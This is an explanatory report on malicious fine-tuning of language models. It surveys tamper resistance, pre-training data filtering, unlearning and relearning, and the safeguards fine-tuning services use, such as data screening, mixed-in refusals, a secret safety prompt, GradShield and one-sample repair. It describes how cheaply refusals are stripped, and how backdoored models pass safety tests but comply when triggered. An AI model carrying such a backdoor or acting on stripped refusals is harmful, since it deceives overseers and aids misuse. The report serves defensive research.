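Few defenders claim their models are impossible to corrupt. Henderson and colleagues presented self-destructing models as one obstacle among several, meant to increase the data, computing and skill an attacker needs. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) go further in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, saying that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can at best make the work burdensome. Qi, Wei and colleagues accept that even the defences they broke may make attacks harder in some cases.

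On the evidence so far, tamper resistance adds very little to an attacker's costs. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on a relatively small model cost about $200, or two cents a step. At that rate, the 66 steps that undid TAR cost $1.32, about 70 cents more than the attack would have cost without TAR. Finding the right settings costs more. A search of 40 trials, as in TamperBench, would cost about $400 if each trial took 500 steps, which might deter a curious teenager but not a criminal group.

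Each step takes more compute on a larger model, but the same post notes that nobody has rigorously studied how the number of steps changes with size. If larger protected models also needed many more steps, the defenders' argument would be stronger. TamperBench shows no sign that size alone helps. With 64 harmful samples and a search of 30 trials, an unprotected Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached a score of 0.93, higher than the 8-billion-weight version's.

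Making an attack modestly harder protects open-weight models less than it seems to, for two other reasons. One successful attacker can publish the corrupted copy for everyone else to download. Attackers can also switch to a similar model without the defence, so they never need to put in more effort than switching would take. Switching is especially attractive with TAR, because the protected model's MMLU-Pro accuracy is 0.18, and nearly any unprotected model of the same size would serve an attacker better.

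The argument is stronger where something else limits the attacker. A company that fine-tunes models for customers can cap the number of steps and remove most harmful samples, which leaves an attack much like the weak one that Booster resisted on Qwen3-8B. Users who damage a model's refusals by accident also aren't searching for the most damaging settings. CRL, one of the published defences in TamperBench, lowered average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 with no noticeable loss of ability, though it did almost nothing against malicious attacks.

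To judge whether a defence is strong enough, a developer has to know how much effort it takes to break, but most tests measure a model only before and after an attack. *TamperTest* tracks safety and ability throughout the fine-tuning and combines them into one measure of resistance. Qi, Wei and colleagues suggest that developers describe their defences as manufacturers describe safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe has withstood an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and it doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks. A similar label for Booster would list the model (Qwen3-8B), the number of fine-tuning steps (64) and the share of harmful samples (2%).

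## Does leaving out dangerous knowledge work better?

The defences in the previous section are meant to protect or hide something that is still in the model. A developer can instead keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing texts about it from the pre-training data. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject, which usually takes far more data than removing its refusals. In most comparisons, filtering the data this way has resisted fine-tuning better than removing the knowledge afterwards, but attackers with the right data can still undo it for less than $100. Filtering also does little against harms such as fraud and abuse, which need no special knowledge.

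### Refusal and ability

Malicious fine-tuning can make a model answer requests that it used to refuse, or give it an ability it never had. Most of the attacks described so far did the first. To teach a new ability, the samples have to supply the missing knowledge or practice.

A model can score low on a test because it refuses to answer, not only because it lacks the knowledge. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025, on written questions about creating biological threats. The model scored zero because it refused to answer, while human experts scored about 20%. After the researchers fine-tuned it, it did better than the experts. Part of that gain came from knowledge that the refusals had hidden.

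### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before gpt-oss was released, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had expert staff and at least a million dollars' worth of computing but could not build such a model from scratch. First they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. For biology, they then trained it on specialist data and taught it to use a web browser better. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking exercises from public competitions.

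They compared the results with o3, an OpenAI model available only as a service. In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On four other tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two models scored about the same on average. Against the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, gpt-oss was usually level or slightly ahead. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat.

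The cybersecurity training barely helped. Scores on the hardest exercises rose by less than the margin of error, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete a simulated attack on a network without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to web browsing and the loss of refusals. Neither helped in cybersecurity, because gpt-oss had never refused those exercises and found useful information online in only 4% of attempts. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly and giving up too soon.

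The researchers fine-tuned only gpt-oss and tested the other open-weight models as released. This gave gpt-oss an advantage in the comparison, which strengthens their conclusion that the model added little to what attackers could already download. The study is weaker evidence of the most an attacker could achieve, because the training sets were small and the researchers did not try putting back the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the pre-training data.

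The study also provides little evidence about the stronger open-weight models of late 2026. Fine-tuning added a modest amount to what gpt-oss could do in mid-2025, but a more capable model starts from a higher level. OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as High in biology as a precaution. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to 12 months, which would have brought them level with ChatGPT Agent between January and July 2026. They knew of no leading open-weight model besides gpt-oss whose developer had reported such fine-tuning tests before release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that attackers still need substantial computing and expertise to fine-tune the largest models.

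### Filtering the pre-training data

To limit what gpt-oss knew, OpenAI filtered hazardous material from the pre-training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues measured the effect of the cut by comparing gpt-oss with a version of o4-mini that had its refusals removed. o4-mini has similar general ability and was trained without the cut. gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so halving those datasets had no visible effect.

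A simple example shows why a partial cut may achieve so little. Suppose a model's error on a subject depends on the number of documents $n$ about it in the training data:

$$E(n) \propto n^{-0.1}$$

Halving $n$ raises the error by only 7%. To double the error, the developer has to remove 99.9% of the documents. The exponent is only an illustration, but models generally learn less from each additional document on a subject.

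O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered far more thoroughly, aiming to remove the kind of biology knowledge that WMDP tests. The first stage of their filter searched each document for terms from a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. About 92% of the pre-training documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier read the remaining documents and removed those it rated as hazardous. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist caught, including many harmless documents.

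Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, on filtered or unfiltered data. The filtered models did no better than chance on WMDP questions when they had to rate each answer without seeing the others, and they lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects. The researchers then attacked the models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about hazardous biology. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pre-training.

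Attackers need much more data here because facts have less in common than refusals do. Learning how one virus spreads may help a model understand a related virus, but it doesn't teach it how to grow either one in a laboratory, so an attacker needs samples that cover the subject.

O'Brien and colleagues think collecting those samples may be the main obstacle, since the computing is cheap. Building the WMDP questions and datasets cost over $200,000, and real weapons knowledge would be harder to assemble than these fairly harmless stand-ins. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that someone who already has the data would need less than $100 of computing to undo the filter.

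An attacker can also put the missing facts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and gave the models each paper's abstract. The filtered models answered well. Circuit Breaking, a method that trains a model to scramble its own activations for hazardous text, stopped them from using the abstracts, but no defence held when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the facts. This is a serious gap for models that can search the web, and browsing was one of the two things that had helped gpt-oss most in biology. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right page could read it without the model. But a model might still help someone understand and combine the pages.

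### Unlearning hides more than it removes

Pre-training a large model again is expensive, so developers would rather remove knowledge from a finished one, which researchers call unlearning. RMU, the method TAR was compared with, pushes the model's activations for hazardous text towards a random direction while preserving those for other text. The model then does badly on questions about the hazardous subject, as a filtered model does.

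To test whether the knowledge is gone, one can fine-tune the model on harmless data that does not contain it. If the knowledge returns, it must still have been in the weights, because the new data could not have supplied it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) calls this return benign relearning and reports that it tends to happen in unlearned models, whereas a model retrained without the forgotten data should ideally still lack the knowledge.

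In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on just ten unrelated samples and recovered most of the hazardous abilities that RMU was supposed to have removed. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites a similar finding that small amounts of loosely related text could "jog" unlearned models back to their earlier behavior. But the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues did not gain knowledge of hazardous biology when fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, while Circuit Breaking quickly stopped working on an unfiltered model. These results are the best evidence that filtering leaves knowledge out and that unlearning mostly hides it.

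Newer unlearning methods may do somewhat better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares methods by how much a model knows after an attack, because how much it regains can be misleading. Suppose one method cuts a model's score from 70% to 30%, and an attack raises it to 55%. Another cuts the score only to 55%, and the attack raises it to 65%. The second model regains less but leaves the attacker with more knowledge. Among models that had forgotten equally well, those with the paper's method added regained less under attack.

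### How much medical text undoes a filter?

Two studies from 2026 tested filtering with medicine as a stand-in for weapons knowledge, since it is harmless and even small models can learn it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases, which preserves more of the surrounding text. When whole documents were removed, their largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. When only the medical words and phrases were removed, it did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the compute. Both methods had a larger effect on larger models.

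The gap was much smaller when they fine-tuned the models on medical papers. For the largest model, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to undo token filtering as to undo RMU, but only 1.5 times as many to undo document filtering. That 1.5-fold advantage is far smaller than the tenfold one O'Brien and colleagues found for filtering documents.

Developers could still train filtered models to refuse. After the same refusal training, Rathi and Radford's token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered other questions. The document-filtered model had more trouble telling medical questions from others and also refused many harmless requests.

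Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to filtering. Their models trained normally on the filtered data, but after every 50 steps they took one step that made medical text less predictable. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{kept}}(\theta) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{medical}}(\theta)$$

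where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $c$ sets the strength of the suppression. The table shows how many tokens of medical papers an attacker needed before each model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to models they had already filtered.

| Weights in the model | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering and RMU | Document filtering and suppression |
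|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 160,000 | 170,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 170,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 160,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 230,000 | 150,000 | 2,090,000 |

In the largest model, suppression made dangerous knowledge about 20 times as hard to restore as filtering alone did. It caused little loss of general ability, but some loss of ability in biology. An attacker would still need little data to undo either defense. If a medical paper has 5,000 tokens, 20 papers would be enough to undo document filtering, and about 420 would be enough to undo suppression.

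These counts are far smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues asked expert questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the text of medical papers. Their models had trained on educational web pages, so the first few papers probably taught them the style and vocabulary of research articles as well as some medicine. A model can learn that style long before it can answer a doctor's questions. On medical exams, the suppressed models still did worse than the filtered ones at the end of the attack, after much more fine-tuning than the table shows.

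### Models of genes and proteins

Filtering is less likely to work in models that learn from biological sequences, because attackers can download much of the missing data from public databases. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells from its training data. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning the version with 7 billion weights could make up for the missing data.

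They fine-tuned it on groups of related viruses but held back one species. Within 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one graphics processor, the model predicted the missing species' sequences about as well as harmless sequences of a kind it had trained on. Fine-tuning was less effective when they held back a whole genus, the next larger group. In one case, 1,000 steps made the genus's sequences only about 20% easier to predict, and in another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference. Removing a single species from the data therefore protects very little if its close relatives remain available.

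Wei and colleagues also tested a more practical skill, predicting how mutations affect a virus. The correlation between the model's rankings and laboratory results rose from 0.03 to 0.16 after about 29 hours of computing on one processor. That is still weak, but close to the result for a protein model trained on unfiltered data.

Maiwald and colleagues measured the effect of filtering more directly by training protein models of the same design, with 8 million to 3 billion weights, both with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at handling viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost ability. This cost more for larger models, but under $80 even for the largest. The tests did not measure the ability to make a dangerous virus.

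It is unclear how model size affects recovery. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more data to recover, as a share of their pre-training data, while Rathi and Radford found the opposite for text. These shares are not directly comparable, because Rathi and Radford gave their larger models more pre-training data, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount.

GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering such models slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them. Maiwald and colleagues suggest also restricting access to the most dangerous data. Their models learned little about one family of viruses from data on others, so an attacker who lacked data on a particular family would have trouble substituting data on other families.

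### Why filtering doesn't suit fraud or abuse

Detailed knowledge of how to handle a dangerous pathogen comes from a small number of technical documents, which a filter can find by their vocabulary. Fraud has no such vocabulary, and a model that can write a polite letter from a bank can also write a fraudulent one. A developer would have to remove most business letters from the training data to remove that ability. Abuse is similarly hard to filter out, since a model needs only common words and some idea of what hurts people.

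O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can durably remove knowledge of precise facts, but not tendencies such as insulting people or complying with harmful requests. They tested models that Maini and colleagues (2025) had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful content. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and some were easier to jailbreak, perhaps because a model has to recognize abuse to refuse it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

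Even with technical knowledge, harmful uses can be hard to separate from good ones. Casper and colleagues describe cybersecurity as an open question, because attackers and defenders need to know much the same things. A model that had never read about software flaws would be less useful for breaking into a hospital's computers, but also for securing them.

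## What can a company that offers fine-tuning do?

A company that runs the fine-tuning can add safeguards before, during and after training. Most work well against some malicious datasets and badly against others, and the usual tests before release do not find backdoors. In 2026, researchers reported the most encouraging result so far, that a few minutes of training on a single refusal could make a corrupted model refuse harmful requests again. By then, fewer companies were offering fine-tuning. OpenAI is closing its service, while Microsoft and Google continue theirs.

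### Screening the data

The simplest safeguard is to screen every sample automatically and reject the harmful ones. The tools available in 2023 did this badly. Qi and colleagues ran three of them on the 100 samples they had used against GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 17% of the harmful requests and 21% of the answers. Google's Perspective flagged 4% and 17%, and the open-source tool Detoxify flagged 6% and 27%. OpenAI's screening of customers' training data flagged none of the samples.

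The samples were easy to recognize as harmful, and Qi and colleagues' GPT-4 judge gave all 100 the worst grade. Perspective and Detoxify were built to find abusive comments, so they can miss polite instructions for a crime.

How well filtering works depends heavily on the tool. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, mixed 100 harmful questions and answers into 1,000 summaries of chat conversations and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the mixture. The model then answered 98% of harmful test requests. When OpenAI's moderation tool first removed the samples it flagged, the model answered 75%. With Llama Guard, a Meta model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, it answered 7%. Neither tool made the model noticeably worse at summarizing. But even a good tool that judges samples one at a time can miss a dataset that is harmful as a whole.

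Microsoft screens a customer's data before fine-tuning GPT-4o or GPT-4 on it. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, the job fails if the data contains violent, sexual, hateful or self-harm content above a set severity. The customer is told which categories caused the failure and isn't charged, but can't change the severity thresholds. OpenAI also rejects training files it considers unsafe.

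Screening requires honest customers to let the company inspect data that may be confidential, and it blocks some legitimate work. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025) describes a job that Microsoft's check blocked because of violent content. The customer needed those samples to build a classifier, and already had permission to change the filters on finished models. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer complains that OpenAI rejected clean data without saying what was wrong with it. Outsiders can't check such complaints. Explaining each rejection precisely would be less frustrating for customers, but it would also show attackers what to change.

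### Mixing in safe samples

The company can also add samples of its own, in which the model refuses harmful requests. In the notation of Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, training then minimizes

$$L_{\text{customer}} + \lambda L_{\text{safe}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{r}{1-r}$$

where each $L$ is an average loss and $r$ is the share of safe samples in the mixture. If a tenth of the samples are safe, $\lambda$ is about 0.11. If half are, it is 1, and the refusals count as much as the customer's data.

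Qi and colleagues added safe samples to the 100 harmful ones they used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ten safe samples cut the harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 72.1%, 50 cut it to 26.4%, and 100 cut it to 23.0%. When they added safe samples to Alpaca, a large set of harmless instructions, 250 cut the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and 1,000 did no better. In both cases the model remained much less safe than it was originally. Qi and colleagues expected this, because the original safety training had used human feedback, while the added samples only gave the model refusals to copy. They did not measure the effect on the customer's task.

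Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, tested Lisa, a method that also adds safety data during fine-tuning. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to write database queries. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, Lisa lowered the model's score on that task from 99.4 to 94.3 and reduced the share of harmful requests it answered only from 15.4% to 12.0%.

The quality of the safe samples matters too. Developers rarely publish their safety training data, even when they publish the weights, so a company that fine-tunes someone else's model has to find a substitute. Fang and colleagues have the model generate the substitute data itself, an approach called generative replay. The model writes requests on safety topics and answers them. Filters remove duplicates, nonsense and off-topic requests. A second model then checks for unsafe answers, which are replaced with safe ones. The resulting samples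 make up a tenth of the training data.

Fang and colleagues fine-tuned four models on five harmless tasks, such as school mathematics and medical questions. The table shows the average share of harmful answers afterwards, with and without safe samples. BeaverTails is a public safety dataset.

| Model | No safe samples | BeaverTails | The model's own samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.95% | 14.01% | 0.50% |
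| Llama 3 | 6.28% | 31.60% | 0.58% |
| Qwen2.5 | 16.41% | 42.21% | 10.70% |
| Mistral | 45.54% | 43.42% | 13.68% |

BeaverTails made three of the four models much more harmful, and Fang and colleagues attribute this to poor samples in the dataset. Samples generated by the models themselves made all four less harmful. Accuracy on the customer's task usually changed by less than a percentage point, but Mistral's fell from 82.4% to 73.1% on a test of what pronouns refer to and from 56.9% to 52.7% on medical questions.

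For Llama 3, almost all of the benefit came from correcting the unsafe answers, which amounted to new safety training on requests it had previously got wrong. Replaying uncorrected samples gave a rate of 5.91%, hardly better than using none. More safe samples did not always help. After training on school mathematics, Llama 3's rate on one set of jailbreak prompts rose from 0.86% to 8.07% when the share of safe samples went from 10% to 30%.

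These customers' data was harmless, and a one-tenth share of safety data is probably far too little against an attacker. Qi and colleagues added ten safe samples to 100 harmful ones, about the same share, and GPT-3.5 Turbo still had a harmfulness rate of 72.1%. A company that fine-tunes its own model has less need for generative replay, since it has the original safety data. For OLMo 2, the only model here whose developer has published that data, the original data worked about as well (0.60%) as the model's own samples.

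### A secret safety prompt

Safe samples have more effect if the company ties them to something the customer doesn't control. *BackdoorAlign* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this by using a backdoor as a defence. The company puts a secret string of text at the start of a few safe samples and adds them to the customer's data, so the model learns to refuse harmful requests whenever the string is present. The company then inserts the string before every conversation, hidden from the customer. Wang, Li and colleagues needed only 11 such samples to bring a maliciously fine-tuned model close to its original safety.

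Other researchers have found the method less effective. In a database test by Zhang and colleagues, it reduced the share of harmful requests that Llama-2 answered from 15.4% to 6.9%, but also lowered the model's task score from 99.4 to 91.5. GPT-4.1's task score fell less, from 100 to 98.4, while its share of harmful requests answered fell from 12.4% to 3.9%. The method also relies on the company running the finished model, because anyone who held the weights could leave the string out.

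### Restricting what the weights can learn

*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) limits the directions in which fine-tuning can change the weights, without adding any samples. It finds the directions in which safety training moved the weights by subtracting the pre-trained model's weights from the safety-trained model's. After the customer's training, it compares the change in each layer with those directions. Where the two differ too much, it keeps only the part of the change that lies along the safety directions. This takes little computation, and a company that developed the model will have both versions.

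Suppose a model has two weights and safety training increased only the first. If a customer's training changes them by −3 and +4, Safe LoRA may reduce this to −3 and 0. This removes a change that might have been useful to the customer but keeps the −3, which reverses the safety training. Such a projection removes changes at right angles to the direction of safety training, but not changes directly opposite to it. Malicious samples push a model back towards complying, so Safe LoRA may let through much of the damage they do. Limits based only on the initial direction of training have another weakness, because training can later curve towards sensitive directions, as Springer and colleagues argue.

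GradShield instead removes the samples that would do the most damage, judging them by their effect on the model and not by their content. In simplified form, a sample $x$ gets the score

$$\nabla L(x) \cdot \nabla S, \qquad S = z_{\text{I}} - z_{\text{Sure}}$$

where $L$ is the training loss and each $z$ is the model's score for a possible first word of its answer to a harmful request. Refusals tend to start with "I" and compliant answers with "Sure", so $S$ measures how far ahead refusal is. One step on the sample with learning rate $\eta$ changes $S$ by about $-\eta\,\nabla L(x)\cdot\nabla S$. With a learning rate of 0.0001, a sample that scores 500 reduces the lead by 0.05, and one with a negative score increases it. A single harmful request is enough for calculating $S$.

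The company first trains the model on all the data and tests whether it is safe. If the model passes, the process ends. If it fails, a program scores every sample, picks a threshold based on the distribution of scores, removes the samples above it and trains again from the original model. The program lowers the threshold if the new model is still unsafe and raises it if the model has become worse at the customer's task. If no threshold works, the company rejects the job.

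Hu and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three sets of harmful samples, each mixed with the 1,000 chat summaries. The table shows the share of harmful requests the model answered. The figures for the third set are averages of five runs.

| Safeguard | Harmful questions and answers | Red-team conversations | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 16% | 75% |
| Safe samples | 93% | 0% | 8% |
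| Secret prompt | 84% | 2% | 11% |
| Safe LoRA | 99% | 18% | 62% |
| GradShield | 1% | 6% | 1% |

None of the methods had much effect on the summaries. On the other customer tasks tested, GradShield lowered the score by at most three points and sometimes raised it.

The gap between the methods is probably smaller than the first column suggests. Hu and colleagues designed GradShield and also ran the rival methods, one of which, mixing in safe samples, had worked far better for Qi and colleagues. GradShield also needs more than one round of filtering when much of the data is harmful. When half the data was harmful, the model answered 26% of harmful requests after one round and 1% after two. When 90% was harmful, it answered 25% after two rounds. The abstract's claim that the rate always stays below 6% is therefore too strong, although a company would have good reason to reject a dataset with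 that much harmful data.

Hu and colleagues put the extra compute for scoring at 25% of a job with four passes through the data, but this leaves out the second training run. A contaminated job needs four passes before the problem is discovered, one for scoring and nearly four more for retraining, so it uses a little over twice the usual compute. Harmless jobs need almost no extra compute.

### Testing the model before release

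GradShield depends on a reliable safety test, and both OpenAI and Microsoft test a fine-tuned model for safety before a customer can use it. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a test in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm and advice on illegal acts. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category failed. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model, using the same approach as for its base models, and doesn't charge for training if it blocks the model. *Customize a model with fine-tuning* says Microsoft also runs safety evaluations before a customer can use a version saved when training is paused.

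A test like this catches damage that screening can't foresee, including accidental damage, but its result depends partly on chance. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested whether measured safety stays the same across 150 fine-tuned versions of two models when only minor details change, such as the random seed used in training. Hu and colleagues cite it as evidence that such measurements are very sensitive to small choices in the testing.

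Even if training were perfectly repeatable, the test result would depend partly on chance. Suppose a company makes 100 harmful requests and passes any model that gives at most five harmful answers. A model that answers harmfully 5% of the time will pass 62% of the time, and one that does so 8% of the time will still pass 18% of the time. Using more requests would make the result more predictable. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, an OpenAI customer reports that a model failed OpenAI's safety test after training with the same data and settings as one that had passed. A reply says that OpenAI had released an update to fix the problem, so the cause in this case was probably a change in the test.

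Backdoors are a more serious weakness. Qi and colleagues trained a backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo whose harmfulness rate was 4.2% on their ordinary test, close to the original model's 1.8%, but 63.3% when the requests contained the trigger. GradShield shares this weakness, and Hu and colleagues explicitly exclude backdoors from its scope.

A company might detect harmful fine-tuning better by examining more than the model's answers. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning*, built an AI agent that examines the training data and the model before and after fine-tuning, then gives the job a risk score. They tested it on eight strong attacks and found that it can detect harmful fine-tuning before the model is released. A company could use the scores to decide which jobs a person should review.

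### Repair with one sample

A company can repair a model that fails instead of discarding it. Zhang and colleagues repaired such models by training each on a single safe sample, a question about getting round security checks with a two-sentence refusal. They picked the sample from 256 candidates, using a two-level search for the one that would best restore the original model's refusals without changing how the model did its new task. They used the same sample for every repair, so a company would need to search only once.

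They first damaged three open-weight models with 100 harmful questions and answers, or with a backdoor, and then trained each on the refusal for ten passes. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model answered, with the backdoor trigger present in the last two columns.

| Model | Original | After harmful samples | Repaired | Backdoored | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% | 92.7% | 0.0% |
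| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% | 82.4% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% | 92.7% | 10.6% |

All three ended up refusing more than they had originally. The repair hardly affected performance on the customer's task. Llama 3 had learned to write database queries from data that also contained 100 harmful samples. The repair cut its harmful answers from 96.7% to 0% and its task score from 97.3 to 97.1. For Llama-2, the repair took about a minute of computing and left its scores for general knowledge and conversation practically unchanged. Those two tests would have revealed a model that refused everything, but they aren't designed to detect one that refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous.

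Zhang and colleagues also repaired GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using ten examples of refusals because the service requires at least ten samples. Harmless training on database queries had made the model refuse less often, which is much easier to repair than the damage from a deliberate attack.

The results for backdoors matter most because the company can repair the model without knowing the trigger or even suspecting that there is one. Since the repair takes so little work, the company could apply it to every customer's model instead of only those that fail a test. That would fix some of the problems the test misses, but not every backdoor. The backdoors in these experiments removed refusals, so one more refusal example is an obvious remedy. There is no similar reason to expect the repair to stop a model from inserting advertisements or running an attacker's program, and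 it can't remove dangerous knowledge that the customer's data has added.

### Why repair can be as cheap as damage

Zhang and colleagues explain the result with the gradient of the loss on safe samples, which determines how a training step on those samples moves the weights. Most of this gradient lies in a few directions, which are nearly opposite to those of the gradient on harmful samples. Training on one refusal therefore reverses much of the change that the attack made to the weights.

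In the earlier toy example, where one weight $w$ controls refusal for all harmful requests, training can also restore refusal. The attack left $w$ at −0.19 and the probability of refusal at 45%. Training on one refusal means minimizing $-\log\sigma(w)$, so with the same learning rate each step raises $w$ by $1-\sigma(w)$, the current probability of complying. The model refuses 82% of the time after five steps and 90% after ten. Progress slows because the steps shrink as refusal becomes more likely.

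A repair this small can work only if the model can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Otherwise, a single refusal would either teach it too little or teach it to refuse everything. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues found that malicious fine-tuning leaves a model's internal signal of harmfulness almost intact. The repair only has to reconnect that signal to refusal.

An easy repair helps a company that holds the weights, because the company can always run it after a customer's training. An attacker with open weights has no reason to run the repair, and if someone else has run it, he can undo it with another handful of harmful samples. Microsoft and Google both let customers further train a model they have already fine-tuned, so a fine-tuning service must repeat the repair and the test after every job.

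### Who still offers fine-tuning

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI has warned that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. OpenAI, which runs the largest of these services, began closing it in 2026. It stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on May 7, and on July 2 it excluded organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The rest can start new fine-tuning jobs until January 6, 2027. They can keep using their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models, which happens on January 14, 2027 for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini.

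| Company | Fine-tuning in 2026 | Models | Safeguards in its fine-tuning documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Existing active customers only, until January 6, 2027 | GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions | Safety test in 13 categories |
| Microsoft | Available in May | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and others, with GPT-5 in a private preview | Data screening and a safety test |
| Google | Available in August | Gemini, including 3.5 Flash | None mentioned |

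Unlike OpenAI, Microsoft extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o for current customers in February, according to its blog post *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026). It trains models with LoRA and lets customers set the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes, which is more control than Qi and colleagues had in 2023. Like OpenAI, it requires at least ten samples, but it tells customers that so few are not "enough to noticeably influence model responses". That may be true of most tasks, but ten harmful samples removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

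Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 samples and describes an optional evaluation of the finished model, for example for fluency. Neither this guide nor Google Cloud's overview of its tuning methods mentions screening the data or testing for safety, though Google may do both. Tessl reported that Anthropic's Claude also remained open to fine-tuning through a cloud platform after OpenAI's announcement.

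An attacker who uses one of these services often gets an older model. OpenAI's guide lists supervised fine-tuning only for the GPT-4.1 family, although the company has since released GPT-5 and GPT-6 models. Microsoft also fine-tunes open-weight models for customers, including gpt-oss-20b, and Google does the same with models including Llama 3.1, according to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*. Safeguards on fine-tuning open-weight models can protect honest customers from accidental damage, but they do little to stop an attacker, who can download the same weights and train them elsewhere.

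## What happens in practice, and what do release rules require?

People fine-tune image generators to produce likenesses of real people, and share thousands of language models that no longer refuse harmful requests. Child-protection bodies have documented serious harm from AI-generated images, although their figures don't show how much of it came from fine-tuned models. For language models, there is good evidence of how many people download them but much less evidence of the resulting harm. As of October 2025, OpenAI was the only leading developer of open-weight language models known to have reported a malicious fine-tuning test before release. EU law requires developers to test the most powerful models, and since December 2, 2026 it has also banned apps that make fake nude pictures.

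### How a few photographs teach a model one face

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion learns by removing noise from pictures. In training, the computer mixes a picture $x$ with random noise $n$, and the network has to work out the noise from the mixture and the picture's caption $c$. In one common form,

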